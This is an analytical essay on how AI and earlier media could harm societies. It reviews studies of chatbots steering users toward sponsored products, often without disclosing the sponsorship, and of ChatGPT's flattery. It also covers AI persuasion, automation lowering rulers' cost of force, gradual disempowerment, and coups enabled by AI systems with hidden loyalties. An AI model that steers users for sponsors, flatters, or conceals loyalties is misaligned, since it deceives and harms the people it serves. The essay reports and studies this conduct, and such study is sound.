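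The flattery came from giving people what they rated highly, which is a commercial aim even when nobody is selling them anything else. It didn't depend on a sponsor, because ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. OpenAI reversed the change after a public outcry, which gives some support to the view that reputation keeps companies honest. But the flattery was so crude that people laughed at it, and milder flattery could have passed the same trials without an outcry.

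### Chatbots with sponsors

Advertising gives developers a more direct reason to steer people. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), Google's advertising revenue alone exceeded $260 billion in 2024. OpenAI has started to put advertisements in ChatGPT. *Monetizing Intelligence* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both say sponsored content should stay separate from a chatbot's answers and not influence them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising.

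In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, suggested, but didn't require, that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. Each model then had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

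Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. American companies made all four and sell them in much the same market, so differences between societies can't explain the spread. A developer's choices matter a good deal even when the commercial incentives are much the same, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that society decides whether AI is safe. A defender of a weaker version could reply that these models had not yet competed for advertising money, and that the ones that sell more might eventually replace the others.

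On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64 per cent of the time to people who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to people who seemed poor. Some of this may have been reasonable, since a high fare hurts a rich passenger less. Recommending a sponsor's harmful product is harder to excuse. GPT-5.1, for instance, recommended a predatory lender in 71 per cent of cases.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happened when a customer had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models suggested the sponsored one, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average, and left out the price 21 per cent of the time. Telling a model to behave better didn't always work. In most conditions, GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored flights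 more often after being told to consider only the customer's interests.

Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments of this kind with twelve models and found that a single request of roughly twenty words from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. This defence didn't apply to harmful sponsored products. It also helps only people who suspect they need it, unless a company builds the request into the assistant.

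None of these tests used real shoppers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They made a fifth of the books "sponsored" at random, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

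| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4 per cent |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8 per cent |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2 per cent |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 per cent |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7 per cent |

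The chatbot that only listed sponsored books first is the closest of these to what OpenAI and Microsoft say they want, and it persuaded people little more than the search page did. Nearly all of the effect came from letting sponsorship influence what the chatbot said. A company that keeps its promise to separate sponsorship from the chatbot's answers therefore gives up a great deal of persuasive power. Labels were a poor substitute, since the small fall with labels, from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, could have been due to chance.

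Outright fabrication was rare. The techniques that best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book made the other books sound worse, such as by adding caveats or describing them flatly. A reader would struggle to object to any one of those descriptions, because each might be true.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment shows that chatbots can redirect people's choices, but it doesn't clearly show that the readers were harmed. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The harm is clearer in the flight tests, where the sponsored ticket cost nearly twice as much.

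These results also allow a rough estimate for the commission example. Some bias was noticed by 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6 per cent of those who used the secretive one. Both figures are above the 10 per cent limit, so steering would have lost money if everyone who noticed had left. It would have lost money even at somewhat lower figures, because many people didn't follow the advice. In every hundred people, 39 more chose a sponsored book with the openly persuasive chatbot than with the search page. At 2 extra units of commission each, they would bring in 78 units, enough to cover the loss of about four customers. Steering would then be profitable only if at least five in six of those who noticed the bias stayed.

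Customers who learn that a chatbot is biased might well stay. When Salvi and colleagues told people which books had sponsors, the share who preferred their book to the dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points, from around a third. However, bias is easier to forgive in a chatbot that recommends books than in one that recommends mortgages. The secretive chatbot would do worse by this estimate, because it lost so much of its persuasive power. With the payoffs assumed here, a company would have little reason to hide its bias unless customers were otherwise very likely to leave.

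### Persuasion beyond shopping

People might be easier to sway in their choice of a free book than in their politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who helped choose the questions and had paid time to prepare. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

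The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average and AI moved them by about 13, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The debaters were still less persuasive than AI after being coached with the AI that had beaten them. In another test, people who had talked to an AI about Save the Children gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity increased donations by 7 pence.

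AI won largely by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, published in *Science* in December 2025, pointed the same way. As *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises it, answers rich in facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the person or using a bigger model. (Other researchers have found that tailoring helps a lot, so that question is still open.)

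Giving people reasons, as the AI did here, can exploit a limit of their judgement even though it looks more like persuasion than manipulation. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a conversation partner was making things up. Someone who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't weigh them all. Whoever runs the AI is exploiting that limit if they know this and don't care whether the claims are true.

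When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A campaign trying to change votes would probably have to talk to people close to the election, or keep talking to them. A shop has an easier task because the effect only has to last until the customer pays.

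### Are small advertising effects and reputation reassuring?

Critics of Galbraith can point out that ordinary advertising has little effect. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated how television advertising affected the sales of 288 brands. The effects were mostly very small, and for most brands the last dollar spent on advertising lost money. If companies with huge budgets and decades of practice can barely increase their sales this way, perhaps people are harder to manipulate than Galbraith feared.

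This is good evidence that viewers aren't helpless, but weaker evidence about the total effect of advertising on what people want, because it measures what happens when one brand advertises a little more in a society already full of adverts. It also suggests that companies will pay for persuasion even when it hardly works.

A conversation with an assistant also differs from a television advert. The viewer knows that it is an advert and can ignore it, whereas the user has usually come for help and is about to make a decision. The assistant can answer her objections and choose how to describe the alternatives. In the book experiment, the adverts most like ordinary ones had almost no effect, which fits the television findings, while the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the sponsored share. The small effects of ordinary advertising are therefore a reason to worry less about adverts shown outside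 the assistant's answer, but not about advice that serves a sponsor.

Hackenburg and colleagues give better reasons to doubt that AI will change minds on a large scale. It is hard to get people to hold long conversations without paying them, and across the media, the number of people who see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. These are serious obstacles for a political campaign, which has to find its voters and get them talking, but much smaller ones for the owner of a popular assistant, whose users start the conversation themselves.

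Reputation and legal liability are supposed to deal with bad advice as they deal with faulty products. When a toaster catches fire, its owner sees it happen and knows who made it. Bad advice is sometimes as easy to notice and trace. If an assistant books a flight at twice the going price, the traveller may find out from another passenger, and can now very easily ask a second assistant to check the first one's work. In such cases d should be fairly high, and a company that wants to keep its customers has a good reason to make its assistant honest.

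It should be much lower when nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. Someone who followed an assistant's advice about a pension, a supplement or a marriage can't know how different advice would have turned out, so reputation is the weakest check in these cases.

Liability works best when someone has said something false. Wu and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had made up. But the models in their tests steered people mostly by choosing what to mention and how to describe it, and a customer would struggle to win damages for a flat description of a good book. Hiding a sponsorship, however, may already count as deception under American consumer law. An assistant should be easier to hold to account than a salesman in one respect, because every conversation leaves a written record. But an investigator could learn very little from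 that record about why the assistant favoured a product, unless the company also had to hand over its instructions to the model.

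## Why would unequal power make AI dangerous?

A company that manipulates its customers still needs their money. Rulers have usually needed more from their subjects, including work, taxes, military service and a fair amount of obedience. People who can withhold these things can bargain, even if they have no vote. If AI could do the work and the policing, rulers and owners would need people much less, and people could end up worse off even if no one had manipulated them.

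### Why elites gave people the vote

In 1831 Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced a bill to give more men the vote. He told Parliament that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did, and that "the Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) accept his explanation and ask why an elite that feared revolution would extend the vote when it could give away some money and keep its power.

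They answered that the poor would not believe a promise to keep paying them. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and an elite that shares its wealth in a crisis can stop when the crisis ends. The vote is a more lasting concession because it lets the poor set taxes themselves.

Suppose a poor family has an income of 6 a year, or 12 in any year when the elite shares its wealth. A revolution would give the family 10 a year, because the fighting would destroy property. If the poor can threaten revolution only one year in ten, the elite will share only in those years, and the family will average 6.6, less than it would get from a revolution. The elite can prevent a revolution by granting the vote, which brings the family 12 every year. But if the poor can threaten revolution nine years in ten, the family will average 11.4 from handouts,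 and the elite doesn't need to grant the vote. A well-organised working class may therefore get welfare instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and got Bismarck's welfare state decades before it got real democracy.

Riots preceded the British reforms of 1832 and 1867, but riots were so common in nineteenth-century Europe that almost any reform would have followed some. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether the elite had come to believe in equality, but object that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Sweden and Germany became democracies. They do attribute British women's right to vote mainly to changing values, so fear is not the only reason elites concede power. They also call the American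 evidence mixed. In 2018 they circulated a correction to the paper, so its exact formulas need some care, though the point about promises does not depend on them.

If AI made revolution hopeless at all times, an elite that thought this way would have no reason to grant votes or money. The theory applies less well to countries that are already democracies, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away.

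### A ruler's calculation

Imagine a ruler with a revenue of 100. If he shares it through public services and gives people some say in government, he keeps 70. He could rule by force instead, but this costs 50 and fails 20 per cent of the time, leaving him with nothing. On average, force leaves him with 0.8 × (100 − 50) = 40, so he shares. Now suppose automation cuts the cost of force to 10 and the failure rate to 2 per cent. Force then leaves him with an average of 0.98 × (100 − 10) = 88.2, so he stops sharing.

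| Situation | Revenue under force | Cost | Failure rate | Force yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 50 | 20 per cent | 40 |
| Force gets cheaper but no more reliable | 100 | 10 | 20 per cent | 72 |
| Force gets more reliable but no cheaper | 100 | 50 | 2 per cent | 49 |
| Both | 100 | 10 | 2 per cent | 88.2 |
| Both, but people under force work less | 60 | 10 | 2 per cent | 49 |
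| Force gets cheaper, but judges and soldiers resist | 100 | 10 | 30 per cent | 63 |

Automation can leave people worse off even if the ruler never uses force. Before automation, he would have given up as much as 60 to avoid a fight. Afterwards, he would give up at most 11.8, less than the 30 he used to share. If people know this, they may settle for very little, and the country may look peaceful.

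People whose work he needs are harder to coerce. If they respond to force by striking or working badly, and revenue drops to 60, even cheap and reliable force leaves him only 49. At these costs, he uses force only if revenue stays above about 81. Surveillance alone might leave people with a good deal of bargaining power, which they would lose once machines could also do their jobs. Similarly, a company facing a strike will offer less if it can replace the strikers.

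Sharing also remains the better choice for a ruler if judges, officers and rival politicians are likely enough to refuse to take part in a crackdown. With force at a cost of 10, sharing is better if a crackdown would fail more than about 22 per cent of the time. Two countries with the same AI but different institutions could therefore end up very differently. Real rulers also have scruples, or fear for their lives, and may count a failed crackdown as much worse than getting nothing.

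### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on the cost of force comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of those contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and firms that make facial-recognition AI.

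Local police bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Some other change, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can affect whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. A program picked out the weather conditions that predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger than in the first comparison.

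They used the weather again to test whether the AI worked. In prefectures where the police had bought more of it, the weather that usually led to unrest caused less of it. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and buying both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by roughly half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no difference either, so the result doesn't just reflect local governments liking new technology.

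Police forces that bought the AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This fits the idea that a ruler who automates needs fewer people, though still some, to carry out his orders.

The evidence that AI reduced later unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to AI purchases. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the effect is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random, so police forces that bought a lot of AI may have cracked down in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues allowed for police hiring and found almost the same effect, but they couldn't measure everything the police did. They also don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

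The study covers one country, so it can't show whether the same cameras would do less harm in a democracy. It also doesn't test the bargaining argument's prediction that officials offer the public less once they have less to fear from it.

Repression also improved the technology. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of nearly half, many of them for commercial customers. They were also more likely to start exporting. If this continues, force could become cheaper for other rulers. Beraja and colleagues point out that Russia already uses facial recognition for political control. But the feedback between state and industry also occurs in democracies, where government contracts encourage innovation, as American military research did with the internet.

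### The comparison with oil states

The other half of the argument concerns revenue. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a source such as oil and so has little need for its people's taxes. Some writers expect AI to do this to every country and call the result an "intelligence curse". Governments build schools and companies pay good salaries partly because skilled people bring in taxes and profits. If AI brings in that money instead, spending on people no longer pays for itself. Nobody with money will then have an economic reason to fund a school, though parents may still want human teachers.

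The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of oil or mineral wealth to harm the countries that have it. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that these political effects may be limited to certain periods, such as the years after the large rise in oil prices in the 1970s, or to certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The evidence Ross summarises is mostly about oil helping dictatorships last, rather than oil destroying democracies.

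Norway is the best-known exception. Oil provides about 30 per cent of its state revenue, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, yet it remains a democracy with generous public services. When it found the oil, it already had competent officials, little corruption, independent courts and an active press. Few countries could count on having all of these when AI revenue arrives. Norway's government also needs its people, because most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil.

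Oman, unlike Norway, was an autocracy. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had the same ruler for decades. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's, is that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies faced a serious threat of revolt and bought people off with welfare.

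Oman's example is therefore less reassuring than Norway's. A ruler with oil money doesn't need his people's taxes, but he still needs soldiers and has to fear a rebellion. If AI also reduced his need for soldiers and his fear of rebellion, he would have less reason to act as Oman's sultan did. Norway's institutions might still work, as long as the people who run them remain loyal to the law.

AI also differs from oil in who could buy it. An oil state can neglect its own people because it sells its oil to foreigners who have incomes. A country that sold AI abroad could do the same, but the world as a whole has no foreigners to sell to. If nearly everyone lost their wages, AI companies would have to sell to governments, other companies or the rich. That might work, as in Pueyo's economy of firms that invest only in their own growth, but it is much less familiar than an oil boom.

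### Losing control without a takeover

The threats so far have come from a ruler with clear aims, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could also lose control of society without anyone trying to take it. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. The paper suggests that people overlook how much this second kind of influence matters, because no society has ever had to do without it.

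In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies produce what people want largely because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did most of the work, people might still live comfortably but influence less and less of what the economy did. In a worse case, like the one Pueyo feared, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

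How bad this gets depends a good deal on who owns the machines. If everyone held an equal stake, rising dividends would make up for falling wages, and people's spending could still influence what the economy produced. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, most people would lose nearly all their economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that even rich owners might leave the decisions to AI, because firms that kept people in charge would be too slow to compete.

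Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on, and a custom that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. AI could create and spread ideas whose survival doesn't depend on people's welfare, and could learn to exploit people's weaknesses faster than people learn to resist. They give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Stories about Sydney got into the data used to train later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make an unrelated model behave much like Sydney.

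The argument is weaker here than for the economy. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually modify their models to keep it from coming back, so people were still in control. AI might make harmful ideas worse, but the old limit on them was already loose, because an ideology can get millions of people killed long before it runs out of followers.

States depend on people for taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. An AI-run state might have less crime and petty corruption while its citizens lost all influence over it. One objection is that governments already support people who will never work, fight or pay much tax, such as many severely disabled people. But they do so partly because other citizens, whom governments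 do need, care about those people and vote, and nobody knows what a government would do if it needed hardly anyone.

One remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This danger is real, but its size depends on how the payments work, because a minister can threaten to withdraw a discretionary payment much more easily than one that the courts enforce as a right.

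The paper is an argument about incentives and doesn't show that people have already lost influence to AI. But it suggests things to measure, such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. If these rose a great deal while wages, public services and voters' influence on policy didn't decline, the argument would look much weaker.

### Sudden seizures of power

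A small group might also take power quickly and on purpose, which would be misuse rather than structural harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think this could happen even in an established democracy, once AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of the top AI projects most likely to try. Such people now need the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems loyal to one leader would make that cooperation much less necessary. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

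Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards meant to restore the need for other people's cooperation. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones with several other parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers costs little compared with the danger, and it would help even if nobody attempted a coup, because faults in one supplier's AI would do less damage.

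Sharing access gives more people a chance to misuse the systems in other ways. Most of the safeguards also depend on the people they are supposed to restrain. A president who wants an obedient system is unlikely to order a thorough audit of it. The safeguards are therefore much easier to put in place early, while leaders still need the people who would insist on them.

### Would people who are no longer needed be defenceless?

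Courts protect pensioners and shareholders whether or not anyone needs their work. A government that seized the savings of people it no longer needed would alarm everyone else with something to lose. This protection is strongest when many people and organisations hold power and none of them could win a fight against the rest. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as a single player, but real elites are divided, and their members need the law to protect them from each other. If one group controlled the courts and the police, it wouldn't have to worry much about alarming anyone. The law also protects only what people already own, so it does little for someone who has always lived on wages.

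Trade might protect those people, because it can be worth hiring someone even if a machine is better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce either 10 meals or 100 reports in an hour, while a person can produce either 5 meals or 1 report. If machine time is scarce, the machine's owner does better to use it for reports and pay a person to cook. But nobody will pay the cook more for an hour's work than the cost of the half hour of machine time needed to make the same 5 meals. If machine time costs $40 an hour, she can earn up to $20 an hour. If it falls to $2, she can earn at most $1. She could still eat if meals became equally cheap, but she couldn't rent a home if demand for data centres kept land expensive. People would probably still find someone to trade with, but might not be able to live on what they earned.

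AI could also strengthen citizens. It can explain a law, find an unusual item in a city's budget, or help a tenant write to her landlord, all of which used to require an expensive professional. But for the ruler to keep sharing, citizens' AI would have to do more than cancel out the gain in reliability from the state's AI. Once force costs only 10, the ruler keeps sharing only if force fails more than about 22 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it did before automation. In China, protesters had smartphones throughout the years that Beraja and colleagues studied, and facial recognition still seems to have reduced unrest. But those years came before modern chatbots, so they are weak evidence of what citizens can do with AI now.

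How much AI helps citizens also depends on whether they have someone to appeal to. If an official wrongly refuses a woman a pension and an independent court can overrule him, a well-argued letter written with AI may be all she needs. If the judge obeys the ruler, a better letter will probably make no difference.

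## Did radio, television and social media do different harm under different institutions?

Broadcasters have had a century to influence people on a large scale, compared with only a few years for AI companies. Economists have used natural experiments to measure the effects of radio and television, comparing similar places that differed in how well they could receive a station.

### German radio before and after January 1933

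German radio carried almost no politics until 1929. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the First World War and Hitler, then introduced pro-government political news, and it kept the Nazis largely off the air until the summer of 1932. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party used radio heavily in the campaign for the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete.

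Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this change to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. They calculated how strong the signal should have been in each place from the transmitters' locations and power. Comparing radio owners with non-owners would have been misleading, because radios were expensive and their owners tended to be richer and more urban. Germans paid a subscription fee to listen, and Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that Adena and colleagues used local subscription rates to check that a stronger signal brought more listeners.

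They then compared how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next in places with good and poor reception. But something else could have changed in the places with good reception during the same years. For example, transmitters tended to be near big cities, where the Depression may have changed politics differently than it did elsewhere.

While the Weimar government controlled radio news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good radio reception. Nationally, it still rose from 2.6 per cent in May 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932. The effect reversed in the campaign of early 1933, when good reception helped the Nazis. Radio also helped them recruit party members as they consolidated the dictatorship.

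The election of March 1933 was hardly fair. Storm troopers attacked the Nazis' opponents, and after the Reichstag fire the police arrested thousands of communists. But this terror could explain the reversal only if it was worse in places with better radio reception. That is possible, and it is the main reason to be somewhat cautious about the result.

Even so, few historical cases come this close to changing only who controls a technology. The listeners and transmitters were much the same in March 1933 as in the previous autumn, but radio's effect on the vote reversed. This strongly supports the view that the harm a technology does depends on who holds power.

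It is harder to say which institutions would have been safer. Weimar governments kept radio under tight control, partly to protect the republic, and in 1932 they put the regional stations entirely in the hands of the state. That control worked against the Nazis for a while, but they inherited it when they took power. Germany's thousands of newspapers had many different owners, so the Nazis had to ban, intimidate or buy them up one after another. Their monopoly on radio may have mattered more to the Nazis than Hitler's skill as a speaker. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) found that his public appearances before 1933 won the party few votes.

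Adena and colleagues also found that, once the dictatorship was in place, antisemitic broadcasts led people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write antisemitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. This happened mostly in places with a long history of hostility to Jews, which they judged partly from medieval pogroms and from votes for antisemitic parties before the First World War. Where there was little such hostility, the propaganda backfired, and places with better reception produced fewer denunciations and letters.

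The government and its broadcasts were the same in both kinds of place, so national institutions can't explain the difference. The broadcasts made people more or less hostile depending on what they already believed. But a tolerant town could not protect its Jewish residents for long, because the regime had police and trains and deported them without needing the neighbours' help.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

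In April 1994 attackers shot down the Rwandan president's jet. Extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government within days and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority, killing at least half a million people by late July. The radio station RTLM urged them on. Leaders of the extremist movement had founded it the year before, and one of the founders had previously run the agency that regulated the media. RTLM told listeners that Tutsis were cockroaches plotting against them, and that nobody would punish people who killed Tutsis.

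Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could hear the station while the next could not. He used software to predict reception in each village and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by other individuals.

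When a village's reception was one standard deviation better, about 12 or 13 per cent more people took part in the violence. Militia violence also rose when neighbouring villages could hear the station. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 of the people prosecuted, or roughly 10 per cent, to RTLM. His figures imply that it accounted for about 29 per cent of the people in militia violence but only 7 per cent of the others. Some 16,000 of the 22,000 extra militia members came from the effect on neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this happened because the broadcasts persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

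Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no such effect, so radio ownership and terrain alone can't explain the result. RTLM also seems to have had more influence where fewer people could read, perhaps because they had nothing to check it against. Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers from across the political spectrum, but few people in the countryside read them, so they did little for people who depended on the radio.

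RTLM influenced listeners partly through manipulation and partly through accurate information. It played on fear by claiming that Tutsis were about to attack, but it also promised that killers would go unpunished, which was true at the time. Someone who wanted his neighbour's land learned from the radio that he could now take it. A station without government backing could have told the same lies, but its promise of impunity would not have been credible.

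Sceptics doubt that radio mattered even this much. Danning points out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured reception, not listening, and had no survey to connect the two. In the median village only a tenth of the area had reception, and only 104 of 1,065 villages had it across at least half their area. Danning also found that including reception did not improve the model's predictions of violence in villages he had left out when fitting it. This is a fair reason for doubt, but a weaker one than it may seem, because if violence varied several-fold between villages for other reasons, a real effect of 12 per cent would hardly improve the predictions.

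The political scientist Scott Straus gives different reasons in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. Fewer than a tenth of Rwandans owned a radio, although people may have listened in groups. RTLM had one 100-watt transmitter in the capital and a weaker one in the west, according to a technician who testified at the international tribunal for Rwanda, but the genocide was nationwide. The killing also began earliest in some of the highest and most mountainous regions, where one would expect poor reception. The tribunal listed about ten occasions when RTLM named people or places and attacks followed. Even twenty times as many such attacks would be a tiny part of the genocide.

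These arguments count heavily against the popular view that radio started the genocide, but Yanagizawa-Drott doesn't claim that it did. He estimates that nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without the broadcasts. A later version of Straus's study, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), also accepts "marginal and conditional effects", including attacks that RTLM instigated around the capital. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, noted that the two accounts can both be right. Straus argued that the broadcasts mattered only because violence had already begun, and comparing villages within a country at war can't disprove that.

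### Father Coughlin in the United States

Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest who mixed attacks on bankers with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. His radio programme had about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s, when the United States had elections, courts and a free press. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) studied the programme's effect on voters.

Coughlin first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then turned against him. Wang traced the change in transcripts of the broadcasts from 1933 and 1936. He then compared American counties where the terrain strengthened or weakened Coughlin's signal. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about two percentage points, according to an abstract in sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang*. The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air. Places with more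 exposure were also more likely to form a local branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

The study uses county vote totals, so it can't show which people changed their minds. Counties with different terrain may also differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on farming. Wang tried to deal with this by comparing places on either side of a sharp drop in exposure.

If the estimate is about right, free institutions did not make Americans immune to a demagogue, but they limited what he could do with his influence. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states, and the candidate Coughlin backed got less than 2 per cent of the vote. Coughlin had no police force and could not silence his critics. He also needed stations to sell him airtime, and by 1940 a new broadcasting industry code had made most of them unwilling to.

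This code gives both sides some support. Private stations had given Coughlin a national audience because he could pay for airtime. They later took it away without a law requiring them to, although they were under public pressure and worried about what regulators might do. But a single country can't show how much the institutions contributed. America in 1936 was recovering from the Depression under a popular president, and Coughlin might have done much better against a weak one.

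### Commercial television in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's television network in Italy is a better test of the argument about consumer society than Coughlin, who wanted to change people's politics. The network only wanted to attract viewers and sell their attention to advertisers. Italy's Constitutional Court allowed private local television in 1976, and parliament passed no comprehensive law on it until 1990. In the meantime Berlusconi, a businessman, combined local stations into the national network, later called Mediaset. It showed films, soap operas, quizzes and cartoons, and almost no news until 1991.

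*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares Italian towns that could receive Mediaset's entertainment channels by the mid-1980s with towns that got them a few years later. When Berlusconi entered politics in 1994, nearly all Italians could watch Mediaset and see the same campaign on it, so the towns differed only in how long they had been watching the entertainment. Berlusconi's party did better by about one percentage point where the channels had arrived early, and this advantage lasted for five elections.

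The effect came mainly from people who had been very young or fairly old when the channels arrived, the age groups that watched the most. The older viewers may have grown attached to channels that later carried Berlusconi's news. The children seem to have changed differently. As adults, they scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests than people of the same age from towns that got the channels later, and took less interest in public life. Durante and colleagues conclude that this made them easier to win over with simple populist messages.

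The percentage point Berlusconi gained is small, and a vote for him isn't a harm in itself. Weaker reading and arithmetic are harms whatever one thinks of him, and they are structural because they could happen without anyone at Mediaset wanting them. The channels bought the programmes that drew the most viewers, and children watched those instead of doing something more useful. That audience was then available to an owner who happened to go into politics. The Italian case therefore supports Wiener's combination of selling and concentrated ownership better than it supports either alone.

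A similar loss occurred in Norway, a much more equal country with much stronger public services. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) used the uneven spread of cable television across municipalities to study its effects. It found that boys who grew up with more access to commercial channels later had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish secondary school, while girls were no less likely to finish. The effect on boys seems to have come from light entertainment.

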